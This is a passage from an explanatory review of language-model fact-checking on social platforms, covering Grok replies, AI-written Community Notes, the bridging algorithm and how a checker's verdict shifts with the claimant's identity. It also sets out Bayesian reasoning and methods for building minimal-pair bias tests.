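# Does it matter who said it? Claimant identity in language-model fact-checking on social platforms

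## How language models check claims on social platforms

Fact-checking on social platforms means judging whether a post is accurate and telling its readers. Large language models now do much of this work. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that can answer questions, search the web and write. A model used as a checker takes in a claim and produces a verdict, which may be a true/false label, a probability, a rating or a short written note. The claimant is the person, account or organisation that the claim appears to come from. On a social platform the claimant is nearly always visible, because a post carries a name, a picture and perhaps a verification badge, with a biography and a follower count one click away.

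Until recently, people checked claims on social platforms. Professional fact-checkers are careful but cannot keep up with the volume of posts, and in January 2021 Twitter, now X, began a pilot that became Community Notes. Contributors write short notes on posts they think are misleading, other contributors rate the notes, and X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta uses a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads instead of outside fact-checking organisations, according to its *Community Notes* page. Crowd-written notes are also slow. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which displayed notes arrived an average of 26 hours after the post, while the half-life of reposts is about 6 hours. Language models appeal mainly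 because they answer in seconds or minutes.

### Three uses

A reply bot answers in public when a user tags it. The best known is xAI's Grok, which operates inside X. When someone writes "@grok is this true?" under a post, an answer appears beneath the question. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 169,137 pairs of prompts and replies from March to May 2025, the first months of the service. Requests to verify a claim made up 17.8% of the prompts, and requests for information another 36.6%. About four in five prompts replied to an existing post, so the bot's input usually included someone else's words. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) cite a count by Renault and colleagues of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025.

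An AI note writer is an automated client that proposes Community Notes, which human raters then accept or reject. Li, De and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that both people and models should write notes but only people should decide which appear. X admitted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme at SpaceXAI, describe its rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new writer must first pass automatic tests on its 50 most recent notes: at least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass an abuse filter, and enough of them must score well on a model that predicts whether a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. After that, its daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is Helpful notes minus Not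 Helpful notes as a share of the total. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. The quota therefore rewards agreement among raters, which is related to accuracy but isn't the same thing.

Models also assist moderators and professional fact-checkers. They sort the queue, look for earlier checks of the same claim or draft a finding, and a person makes the decision. DiResta (2026) describes a small system of this kind in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. Several models triage posts about US elections, draft notes and check one another's drafts, and DiResta approves each note before it goes to the raters. X launched a shared version, Collaborative Notes, in February 2026. When a contributor makes a request, a model drafts a note, and contributors then refine it through ratings and suggestions (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write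 the first draft*).

### One post, from selection to display

Suppose an account posts a photograph of discarded envelopes and writes that its county threw away 4,000 mail ballots. The post has to go through selection, claim extraction, retrieval, verdict, wording and display, and information about the account can enter at each step.

For a reply bot, selection takes a single user with a question. Note writers draw on feeds that X assembles from user demand. The smallest feed holds about 428 posts a day, each with several explicit requests for a note. The largest holds about 24,000, and one indirect signal, such as a question to Grok, is enough to put a post there. X's own note writer, the Community Writer, then applies what Miller and colleagues call the Notable Post Model, which predicts whether a post will end up with a Helpful note. Its inputs include the author's follower count, posting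 history, verification status, record of earlier notes and status as a known parody account. On the largest feed it let through only 17.1% of posts in June 2026. So the claimant's profile affects whether the ballot post gets a check at all, before any model has considered the ballots. (Which posters get corrected more often, and whether that is fair, is a separate matter.)

Claim extraction identifies what the post alleges, which requires some information about the claimant. "My county" can be identified only if the biography or an earlier post in the thread gives a place, and a parody account may not be alleging anything. The Community Writer extracts claims as part of the writing step, with the whole post in the model's prompt.

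In retrieval, the system searches for documents and adds them to the model's input before the model judges the claim. The Community Writer's models can search the web and X, and can fetch posts, images, video and user profiles. A search on the ballots returns material about the county, but the system can also search on the account and find material about the person, including past falsehoods and awards. Direct evidence is often hard to get. DiResta found that state and local government sites frequently block automated retrieval, so the bot had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official had already published. Cues about the claimant probably influence the model's judgment more when the input contains little else, but this is a conjecture, and none of these system descriptions includes a test of it.

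At the verdict step, the model's input contains everything gathered so far: the post, the handle, the badge, the thread and the search results. The model can also draw on what it learned about the speaker in training. Training text contains a great deal about presidents, ministries and celebrities, and almost nothing about an account with forty followers. Deleting the name from the input doesn't fully remove this influence, since a well-known sentence may be enough to identify its speaker.

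The next step is wording the note. It can say that the county denies the claim or that this account has made the claim before, and the choice matters to readers even if the judgment is the same. The Community Writer samples up to three drafts from each of two Grok models and passes the best ones to other models that reject weak notes. One of these, which handles posts with images or video, receives a high-resolution screenshot of the post. Such screenshots ordinarily show the author's name, picture and badge, so a builder who removes those fields from the text prompt could still pass them to the model through the image.

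A reply bot's answer is posted immediately, but a proposed note first goes to human raters, who can see the post's author. While they rate, another model checks the incoming ratings every 60 seconds and deletes notes that look unlikely to succeed. Most posts never get a proposed note. Of the 682,889 posts in the largest feed over four weeks in June 2026, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 and submitted notes on 8,981. Of the posts with submitted notes, 946 got a Helpful note.

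### The bridging algorithm

The rule that decides on display is the bridging algorithm. Before 28 February 2022 Community Notes used a majority rule, under which a note became Helpful when at least 84% of its raters marked it so. A large enough group of like-minded raters could meet that standard alone. The replacement predicts each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

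A rating of Helpful counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. The general mean μ is the overall level of ratings, and the rater intercept iᵤ measures how generous rater *u* is across all notes. The viewpoint factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a line that the algorithm infers from past ratings, without information about anyone's politics. Their product is positive when rater and note lie on the same side of zero and negative when they lie on opposite sides. The note intercept iₙ measures the note's appeal after allowing for generosity and shared viewpoint, and it determines whether the note appears. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) interpret iₙ as the sum of what is left of each rating after subtracting the general mean, the rater's generosity and the viewpoint product, divided by the number of ratings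 plus a small constant. The constant pulls notes with few ratings toward zero.

A small example shows how this differs from a majority vote. Let μ be 0.2 and let every rater have an intercept of 0. Eighteen raters sit at +1 on the viewpoint line and two sit at −1. The larger group all mark note A Helpful, and the smaller group both mark it Not Helpful. Note B gets twelve Helpful, three Somewhat Helpful and three Not Helpful ratings from the larger group, and one Helpful and one Somewhat Helpful from the smaller. For note A, the larger group's ratings give 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and the smaller group's give 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0, so iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = 0.5. For note B, both groups average 0.75, so fₙ = 0 and iₙ = 0.55.

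| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, 18 raters at +1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Mean rating, 2 raters at −1 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Share of ratings that are Helpful | 90% | 65% |
| Note intercept iₙ | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Old majority rule (84%) | displayed | not displayed |
| Bridging rule (0.40) | not displayed | displayed |

The real system estimates all the quantities together from hundreds of millions of ratings and penalizes large estimates, so its values would differ a little from these.

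In the 2026 literature, the threshold is still 0.40, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) and Bertani and colleagues. Bertani and colleagues add that a note becomes Not Helpful at −0.08 or below. Notes in between stay in Needs More Ratings. An intercept of 0.40 isn't sufficient by itself. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists further conditions in the deployed system, including a viewpoint factor smaller than 0.5 in size (which note A would also fail) and a minimum balance of favourable ratings. In practice, a note also needs about ten ratings.

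The formula has no term for the post's author, so the author's identity can affect the outcome only through the raters. If one camp rejects every note on a politician it likes, the model will attribute this to a difference in viewpoint and the notes will stay hidden, even if they are sound. The model's single viewpoint line can also miss other divisions among raters. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model on 212.9 million ratings and found a second axis, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those near the middle of this axis and 11.7% of those furthest out. The two researchers acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. The finding still matters for claims by or about health agencies and statistical offices, because those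 disputes may be more about the institution than the party.

### How much checking, and how good

The best comparison of reply bots with Community Notes comes from Wack and Warren, who took a 10% random sample of verification requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and matched the posts with public Community Notes data. Of the 29,294 posts in their final sample, 84.4% had no note written on them, and only 968 (3.3%) had a displayed note. Grok had given 30,390 answers on the same posts, about thirty for every post with a displayed note. That ratio overstates Grok's reach compared with notes, because everyone who sees a post also sees its displayed note, whereas Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies typically reach small audiences.

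The two systems also differ in whether they can publicly confirm a claim. Contributors may write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but X's rules prevent such notes from being displayed. Grok can publicly call a post true, and it did so for 51.4% of the 19,042 posts on which it gave a true or false verdict. These verdicts may be wrong. In the study by Renault and colleagues, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 posts, close to the 59.3% rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

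The daily number of Helpful notes on X rose by 86.0% between September 2025, just before X admitted AI writers, and September 2026, according to Miller and colleagues. This comparison doesn't show how many notes people would have written without the AI writers. But in June 2026, 42% of the posts with a Helpful note had no note proposed by a human, which suggests that a good part of the increase is extra coverage.

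Automated writers now produce most of the Community Notes that readers see on X. Indicator, a news site that follows the programme, put their share of Helpful notes at 11% in December 2025 and roughly 18% in early January. By mid-May the public tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* showed 53.6%, and Indicator traced half of all visible notes to eight accounts. DiResta (2026), writing with Indicator's editors in *Briefing*, reported in October that X itself ran the bots behind most of the published notes, so Indicator's description in May of the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers was largely mistaken. In September six accounts run by X wrote 55% of all Helpful notes and more than 90% of the notes from AI writers. Human raters still have to approve each note, but any habit these few models have in how they treat claimants would now affect most of the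 programme's output.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports the most careful test so far of the quality of AI-written notes. From November 2025 to January 2026, the two MIT researchers ran their own automated note writer on X and published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. Only 13.07% of the model's notes reached Helpful status, against 18.02% of the human notes, but the comparison favors the human notes. X released posts to automated writers only after enough users had flagged them, so where a post had both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The model's notes also had a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes, and the bridging formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero.

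Li and Bakker also looked at individual ratings. Raters in the political centre scored the model's notes about 0.10 higher on the 0-to-1 scale. The advantage was about the same among left-leaning raters, but the estimates imply a difference of only roughly 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Li and Bakker describe the notes as better received across the political spectrum. The raw averages point that way in all three groups, but the evidence for right-leaning raters is weak. In a second analysis, they recomputed the scores using only raters who had rated every note on a post. The model's notes scored higher, 0.21 to 0.18, a small but statistically significant gap. The difference in the share reaching Helpful status was not significant.

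A larger count seems to favour the bots more strongly. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, published in June 2026 by the US think tank R Street, covers 31,464 notes that 24 automated accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. These made up 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of those rated Helpful. X displayed 18.0% of the automated notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes rated either Helpful or Not Helpful, 88.8% of the automated notes and 68.5% of the human ones were rated Helpful. Part of this gap arises because the bots worked from feeds of posts that users had already questioned, while people wrote on whatever they liked. Another part arises because only 82.4% of the human notes called the post misleading, and the rest could never have been displayed. Excluding those raises the human display rate to about 10.8%, still well below 18.0%.

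These figures all measure whether raters approved of a note, which is at best a proxy for whether it is true. None of the studies kept a claim the same while changing the name attached to it.

### The attribution effect

The attribution effect is the change in a verdict when the wording of the claim stays fixed and only the stated claimant changes. If V(c, a, u) is the verdict on claim *c* from claimant *a*, where *u* is whatever the user asking has revealed about their own opinion, the attribution effect is V(c, a₁, u) − V(c, a₂, u). For example, if a checker gives a sentence a 0.70 probability of being true when it comes from a health ministry and 0.55 when it comes from an anonymous account, the effect is 0.15. For a checker that returns only labels, the effect is a change of label, such as from "true" to "false". The definition covers these changes whether or not they are mistakes. The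 content of the claim must also stay the same, which excludes sentences like "we cut unemployment" because they make a different claim when a different government says them.

People often confuse the attribution effect with a model's general political lean, which concerns *c*. A model leans if it tends to accept claims that favour one side and reject claims that favour the other, whoever makes them. Such a model might always reject the statement that tax cuts raise growth, whether a Republican or a Democratic senator makes it. It would then have a strong lean but no attribution effect. Another model might treat left-wing and right-wing claims evenly on average, yet rate a given sentence lower when it has a Republican's name on it. These cases are hard to separate in live data because Republicans and Democrats post different things.

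Sycophancy, or agreement with the user who asks, concerns *u*. A model may answer "Is this true?" and "this is obviously false, right?" differently, even about the same post by the same author. Some users on X ask Grok about their own posts, which makes it hard to separate the influence of the claimant from that of the questioner. Renault and colleagues found that users who sent fact-checking requests to Grok skewed Republican, while those who sent them to Perplexity skewed Democratic. A gap between the two bots' verdicts on a party's politicians could therefore come from the claimants, their claims or the people asking.

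A checker with an attribution effect of zero could still treat claimants very differently if its selection step sends some accounts' posts for checking far more often than others'. The attribution effect covers only posts that receive a verdict, and the Notable Post Model runs before the verdict.

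## When a checker should take the claimant into account

An attribution effect is an error only if the verdict should have stayed the same, so test designers have to decide beforehand which changes are acceptable. Suppose an anonymous account and the county's election clerk each post that the county threw away 4,000 mail ballots. Most people would find the clerk's post more believable, since the clerk handles the ballots and has a reason to keep quiet about such a mistake. Few people would accept a similar difference in credibility between a man and a woman who both say they saw the ballot envelopes in a bin.

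### The case for ignoring the claimant, and the reply

Whether the county threw the ballots away doesn't depend on who posts the claim. Fairness also seems to favor ignoring the claimant, because two people who say the same thing can expect the same answer. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, uses "Platonic" for the view that an AI system should judge an argument on its logic and evidence and treat the source as a distraction. Loi accepts this view for mathematical proofs and other cases where the evaluator can inspect everything that matters.

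However, most of what a model reads is testimony, in which someone reports a thing the model can't inspect. For testimony, Loi defends a "Liberal" position (in the constitutional sense, not the party-political one). Facts about the speaker are part of the evidence here, so a checker that ignores them discards information. An oncologist is better placed than a nutritionist to know whether chemotherapy works. A speaker's past accuracy also counts, and so does whether the statement goes against the speaker's interests. A tobacco executive who admits that smoking is dangerous may deserve more belief than a campaigner who says the same.

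Under Loi's conditions for statements against interest, the person must really have made the statement, it must genuinely go against their interests, and the evaluator must know enough about the context to judge it. The first condition is probably the hardest to meet on a social platform, because a forger would also invent a surprising admission. Loi therefore wants evaluators to separately assess the quality of the argument, the credibility of the source and the plausibility that the source said it.

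Models don't reliably take the claimant into account. In an exploratory audit, Loi found that Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating of an argument for Germany's constitutional debt brake from 0.65 to 0.60 when the argument was attributed to Saskia Esken, a Social Democratic leader, explaining that the position didn't fit her party. In another run, it raised its rating of an argument for reforming the debt brake from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because support from such a person suggested a strong economic case. Both politicians appeared to be arguing against the position expected of them, yet the model lowered one rating and raised the other. These results are only suggestive because the ratings came from successive turns of single conversations. However, Loi's later preregistered experiment also found that a source's effect depends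 on what the argument says.

A Platonist could answer that designers should write the exceptions down in advance, with rules for when expertise counts and how much weight to give an admission. Loi replies that what people and institutions stand to lose by speaking out varies so much that the list would never end. This reply seems weaker for a fact-checker than for a general assistant, because a platform has to defend its verdicts to the people it corrects, and Loi accepts that two systems following the same Liberal norms could reach different judgments. An auditor could check verdicts against even an incomplete list of permitted reasons.

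The fairness argument is harder to answer. A Liberal can say that equal treatment means applying the same standards to everyone, even if the results differ. That defends a private estimate of probability, but a published label appears to describe the sentence, and the same sentence can't be true when one account posts it and unsupported when another does. Pooling the evidence removes much of the conflict. If the clerk has said that the county threw the ballots away, that statement is evidence no matter who repeats it, and a checker that finds it should raise its estimate for the anonymous post too. Different verdicts on the same sentence are therefore easiest to defend when the checker has only one claimant's word to go on. Minimal pairs create this situation because each prompt shows a single claimant, but a live checker that can search should meet it less often.

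### Testimonial injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the standard account of how listeners misuse a speaker's identity. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice about who a speaker is leads a hearer to give them less credibility than the evidence warrants. Fricker calls it "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower" (quoted in *The Inconsistency Critique*, 2026). Doubting a witness because of her accent is an injustice of this kind, but a checker can doubt an account that has invented three earlier ballot stories without committing one. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) adds that models can absorb such prejudices in training and amplify them in their output.

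Accurate group averages are a harder case. If accounts from one party really do post more falsehoods, a purely statistical checker would treat every member's claims as less likely to be true from the start, and honest members would be penalized for what others had posted. Loi borrows a test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, under which a policy fails if people who want a cooperative, self-correcting inquiry could reasonably reject it. An honest member of the party surely could. Party may still matter because it helps to show which statements would be damaging for a politician to make. Loi requires that such expectations rest on documented commitments, records and public statements, since relying on stereotypes would bring back the injustice that Fricker describes.

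A hearer can also wrong a speaker by not listening at all. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, using a game that has an exact answer. A red urn holds mostly red chips, a blue urn holds the same share of blue ones, and the model has to estimate which urn is in play. The model sees one chip. Another participant then draws from the same urn and reports a colour, truthfully 80% of the time. The researchers did not tell the model that figure, and it had to state how reliable it thought the participant was.

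Bayes' rule gives the correct weight for the report. If *p* is the share of red chips in the red urn and *q* is the reporter's reliability, a report of "red" is likelier under the red urn than under the blue one by a factor of

[(1 − p) + q(2p − 1)] / [p − q(2p − 1)]

With *p* at 0.7, a perfectly reliable report has a factor of 2.33 and an 80% reliable one has a factor of 1.63. At *q* = 0.5 the factor is 1, so the report provides no evidence about the urn. If the odds start even and we ignore the model's own chip, an 80% reliable report should raise the probability of the red urn to 0.62, but a model that sets *q* to 0.5 will leave it at 0.50.

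Arnold and colleagues then changed only the participant's description. The widest gap appeared in OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna at high reasoning effort, which discarded the participant's report by setting *q* to exactly one half in 46% of sessions when the participant was described as Black and 9% when described as white. In the other sessions, it rated participants described as Black slightly more reliable, at 0.85 against 0.81. An audit of only those sessions would have found a small advantage for participants described as Black, even though the model discarded their reports more often. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report, and OpenAI's larger gpt-5.6-terra discarded somewhat more reports from participants described as white.

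A model told to ignore the claimant can also ignore what the claimant reported, although this result comes from an urn game, which differs greatly from checking a disputed post. When a prompt called the participant's description irrelevant and asked for the same assessment as for any participant, the model discarded 63 to 93% of the reports in every group, including those from participants with no description. Evidence about accuracy worked better. Over twelve rounds, the researchers scored the models' estimates and showed them after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between participants described as Black and those described as white was below 0.02 in four of five configurations.

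### How much the claimant should count

Bayes' rule also limits how large a justified effect can be. Suppose a checker has good reason to start claimant A at odds of 1:1 and claimant B at 1:3, which means B's claim is three times likelier to be false than true, a 0.25 probability of being true. Both make the same claim, and the checker finds the same evidence for each. The checker then multiplies each claimant's odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

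| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Probability for A | Probability for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no other evidence) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

For B, a ratio of 20 turns odds of 1:3 into 20:3, or a probability of 0.87. The claimant should therefore matter less as direct evidence gets stronger. If ballot records have nearly settled the question and a checker still scores A and B 0.25 apart, most of that gap is a mistake, even if B's low starting odds were justified.

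This holds only once the evidence is fairly strong. At a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 the gap is 0.27, slightly wider than with no evidence, and it doesn't fall below 0.25 until the ratio passes 3. A's odds remain three times B's throughout, but strong evidence pushes both probabilities so close to 1 that they differ very little.

Labels can make a small justified gap look large. Suppose a checker calls a claim "true" at a probability of 0.90 or above. A claim from A then needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 9, and the same claim from B needs at least 27. If the ratio is 20, the checker labels the claim "true" for A but not for B, although the probabilities differ by only 0.08. A flip rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a checker gave the claimant too much weight.

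The calculation also assumes that the evidence is separate from whatever set the starting odds, and retrieval can easily break this assumption. Suppose B starts at 1:3 because of past falsehoods, and a search on B's account returns an article about those same falsehoods. If the checker treats the article as fresh evidence, three times likelier if the new claim is false, B drops to 1:9, or 0.10. Direct evidence with a ratio of 20 then lifts B only to 0.69, when the correct figure is 0.87. The checker has counted one record twice. (How closely models follow a source's stated accuracy in practice is an empirical question for tests of authority.)

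### Why a fact-check record misleads

Past fact-checks are an obvious basis for starting odds. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a widely used dataset of about 12,800 short statements rated by editors at the US fact-checking site PolitiFact. The dataset also includes a "credit history" for each speaker, which counts their statements by rating. Mitt Romney's has 19 rated "pants on fire", 32 "false", 34 "barely true", 58 "half true" and 33 "mostly true". The credit history omits PolitiFact's sixth rating, "true", so it can't be used to work out what share of a speaker's checked statements were rated "true".

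The counts in a speaker's history include the statement that the model is supposed to judge, so Wang tells users to subtract it first. Otherwise the answer leaks into the input. If PolitiFact has checked a speaker only once, a history showing one "false" reveals the verdict.

The larger problem is selection, which subtraction doesn't solve. Fact-checkers look into statements that seem doubtful and leave most routine true ones alone. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) collected 1,957 PolitiFact checks from October 2021 to November 2022. PolitiFact had rated 1,426 of the statements "false" or "pants on fire" and only 48, about 2%, "true". Because PolitiFact doesn't choose statements at random, that 2% is not a reliable estimate of how many public statements are true.

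Selection can also make equally honest speakers look different. Suppose two politicians each say something false 10% of the time. If fact-checkers are 10 times more likely to pick a false statement than a true one from the first politician, 53% of that politician's record will be false. If they are 30 times more likely to pick a false statement than a true one from the second, perhaps because more journalists follow that politician's mistakes, 77% of the second politician's record will be false. On X the difference could grow over time, since the Notable Post Model selects posts partly by their author's record of earlier notes.

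A claimant's fact-checking record is better evidence if the checks covered all of their statements on a subject, or a random sample of them. Few claimants have such a record. Most accounts have no record, and that is not a reason to doubt them.

### When the speaker changes the meaning

A checker cannot rate some claims, such as "I voted for it", without knowing who is speaking. In the dataset of Pelrine and colleagues, three annotators labelled 449 of the 1,957 statements impossible to evaluate as written, either because missing context made the claim unclear or because the statement contained no claim. GPT-4 declined to rate some statements of this kind in the older LIAR data, including "I said no to these big bank bailouts", which cannot be checked without knowing who said it and which bailouts they meant. A tester can avoid the problem by naming the speaker in the claim ("Senator Smith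 voted for the bill") and then varying who posts it.

A checker should also consider the claimant when a post may be satire. If a parody account announces a ban on Mondays, the checker should usually give no verdict. If another account copies the joke and presents it as news, that account is making a false claim, even though the words are the same.

Moderators decide whether a post breaks the rules, and who wrote it can matter even when truth isn't in question. The best-studied case is the reclaimed slur, a term of abuse that members of the targeted group use among themselves in pride or friendship. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities about 300 short texts, roughly half of them from Twitter, that each contained one of three slurs. The annotators said whether they would want a model to report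 each text as hate speech if its author belonged to the targeted group, and if the author didn't. For two of the three slurs, they tended to want fewer texts reported when they assumed an in-group author. Authorship made less difference when they thought a text was derogatory.

The annotators also disagreed with each other. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.18 for in-group authors and 0.15 for out-group authors. The sample is small and was recruited through AI research networks, so it can't represent these communities. Even so, the low agreement casts doubt on the idea that a platform could find the right answer by asking a few members of the group.

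Models respond to the poster's identity. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, Davidson (2025) gave models a hate-speech policy and simulated posts that varied the slur, the user's demographics and other details, then compared the models' decisions with those of 1,854 people. *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (Davidson, 2025), a companion paper, describes 210,000 such posts, made as images resembling screenshots and covering every combination of user identity, slur, cursing, topic and engagement figures. Participants saw fifteen random pairs and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break the policy. When both posts were equally offensive, Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning sometimes referred to the user's identity or the engagement figures.

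The larger models in Davidson's main study made decisions close to those people made, but demographic biases remained, particularly in smaller models. Prompting could make the models more sensitive to context but could not eliminate that sensitivity. A model's agreement with people is weak evidence that an effect is justified, because people may share the prejudice.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reached a much less favourable result. Chance and Chang ran eight language-model systems on the 300 texts from *IYKYK* without naming the authors, and compared the outputs with the annotators' majority view of whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is again chance. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation beat that, and only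 with extra definitions in the prompt. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. The posts in Davidson's study showed who was speaking, and the benchmark was a general sample of US adults. Chance and Chang withheld the author's identity and used community members as the benchmark. Their audit covers models from 2024, so newer ones may do better, but no model can identify a speaker from text that doesn't reveal who they are.

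Supplying the identity may not be enough either. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024) told five models about the writer's identity and saw limited improvement. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) trained a system to infer LGBTQ+ membership from Italian and Spanish posts, and the system did about as well as a strong baseline that lacked that step. Guessing users' sexuality would create a serious privacy risk for no demonstrated gain.

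### A rule for sorting the effects

A tester can put these questions to any difference in verdicts, in this order:

1. Does the claimant change what the post asserts, or whether it asserts anything? If so, rewrite the claim to fix its meaning and compare again.
2. Does direct evidence settle the claim? If it does, any gap larger than reasonable starting odds could still produce is unjustified. In the example above, that limit was 0.02 at a likelihood ratio of 100.
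3. If evidence doesn't settle it, does a documented fact about this claimant bear on this claim? Access, expertise, a comparable record or a real cost of speaking would qualify. The effect is justified if the checker treats such facts alike for everyone, counts them once and gives them a weight that Bayes' rule can support.
4. Does the difference rest only on a name, a group or a stereotype? Then it is unjustified.
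5. Is the relevant fact unreliable, or do informed people disagree about whether it should count? Then the effect is disputed.

| Pair of claimants | Effect on the verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Election clerk and anonymous account, no records available | Justified | The clerk has access to the ballots |
| The same pair after an official count | Unjustified if more than a trace remains | The count outweighs the clerk's position |
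| Man and woman who report the same sight | Unjustified | Gender has no bearing on what they saw |
| Members of two parties with different average accuracy | Unjustified | Honest members would pay for others' posts |
| Minister who admits a failure and opponent who alleges it | Justified if the admission is authentic | The admission costs the minister something |
| Politicians with different PolitiFact histories | Disputed | Selection may explain the difference |
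| In-group and out-group users of a reclaimed slur | Disputed | Community members disagree |

An audit should report disputed effects separately and leave them out of the error count. The platform then has to choose and publish a policy for them, so that later tests can show whether the checker follows it.

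## How to test whether a verdict depends on the claimant

To see whether a checker follows its policy on claimants, a tester shows it the same claim under different names and compares the verdicts. A careless test can find an effect that comes only from a change of wording, or miss one because the model never reacted to the account details. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) tested whether models doubt a claim more when the poster has a lower-status job. They give the most detailed account of how to run such a test well, partly because they report which of their earlier findings did not hold up.

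### Choosing the claims

The tester needs claims whose truth someone has already established. A tester can detect a verdict that changes with the claimant without knowing whether the claim is true, but needs known answers to tell whether the model can do the task and whether the claimant's influence makes its verdicts worse. AlDahoul and Zaki took PolitiFact claims from an extended version of LIAR, keeping those rated "true" or "mostly true" and those rated "false" or "pants on fire", and dropping the ratings in between. This makes the correct answers clearer but excludes borderline claims, where the claimant probably matters most.

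The next step is to remove wording that reveals the speaker. AlDahoul and Zaki excluded first-person claims and claims that begin with "Says". Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, gave each LIAR statement a male, a female and a neutral version of the speaker's job title. They discarded job titles that identify a person, such as "Co-founder of Microsoft", and statements that disclosed the speaker's gender. "For the past year, I was censored and muzzled" still passed their filter. That sentence makes a different claim for each speaker, so a changed verdict isn't clear evidence of bias.

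### Building the pairs

AlDahoul and Zaki invented social media users, each with a short biography giving a city, education, age, star sign and follower count. Within each minimal pair, they changed only the job, for example from "line cook" to "CPA at a regional firm". They gave each user two lower-status and two higher-status jobs so that the result didn't depend on one phrase, and chose an education that was plausible for all four.

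A test result is hard to interpret if two things change at once. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) compared a false finding that arrived as a tool's output with the same finding in prose attributed to a person. In one model, deference to the false finding rose from 7.7% to 76.9%. Both the attribution and the form of delivery changed, so either could explain the difference.

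Even a one-word change to a claimant's attribute also changes the text, which can itself affect the verdict. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical questions, and the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. A test therefore needs a harmless edit of similar size for comparison. On one triage question, paraphrasing changed the answer 6% of the time when 5% of the text was reworded, and 14% of the time when 60% was. In a profile, changing the star sign is a convenient harmless edit.

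The format of the cue also matters. AlDahoul and Zaki report that in the open model OLMo-2 32B, training raised doubt about lower-status posters by 0.023 on the probit scale when the job appeared in a natural biography, but by only 0.001 when it appeared on an explicit profile card. On this scale, 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points when the probability is near one half. A tester should use the same format that the platform gives its checker.

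The test also needs a blind condition, in which the model gets the claim with no account information. This condition measures the model's accuracy without a claimant and shows whether a given name raises or lowers the verdict. Loi's preregistered experiment had no such condition, so it could measure the gap between two sources but couldn't show whether one source had raised the verdict or the other had lowered it.

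Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, show how misleading a test can be without a no-speaker baseline. They asked six small open models a question, inserted lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers when the lines had no speaker and 79.4% when the same lines came from a panel of expert professors. When simply asked to double-check, they abandoned only 10.3%. The panel therefore added 12.9 points, and most of the effect came from the repeated answer. Without the no-speaker condition, the 79.4% would have looked like strong deference to experts.

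### Asking the question and recording the answer

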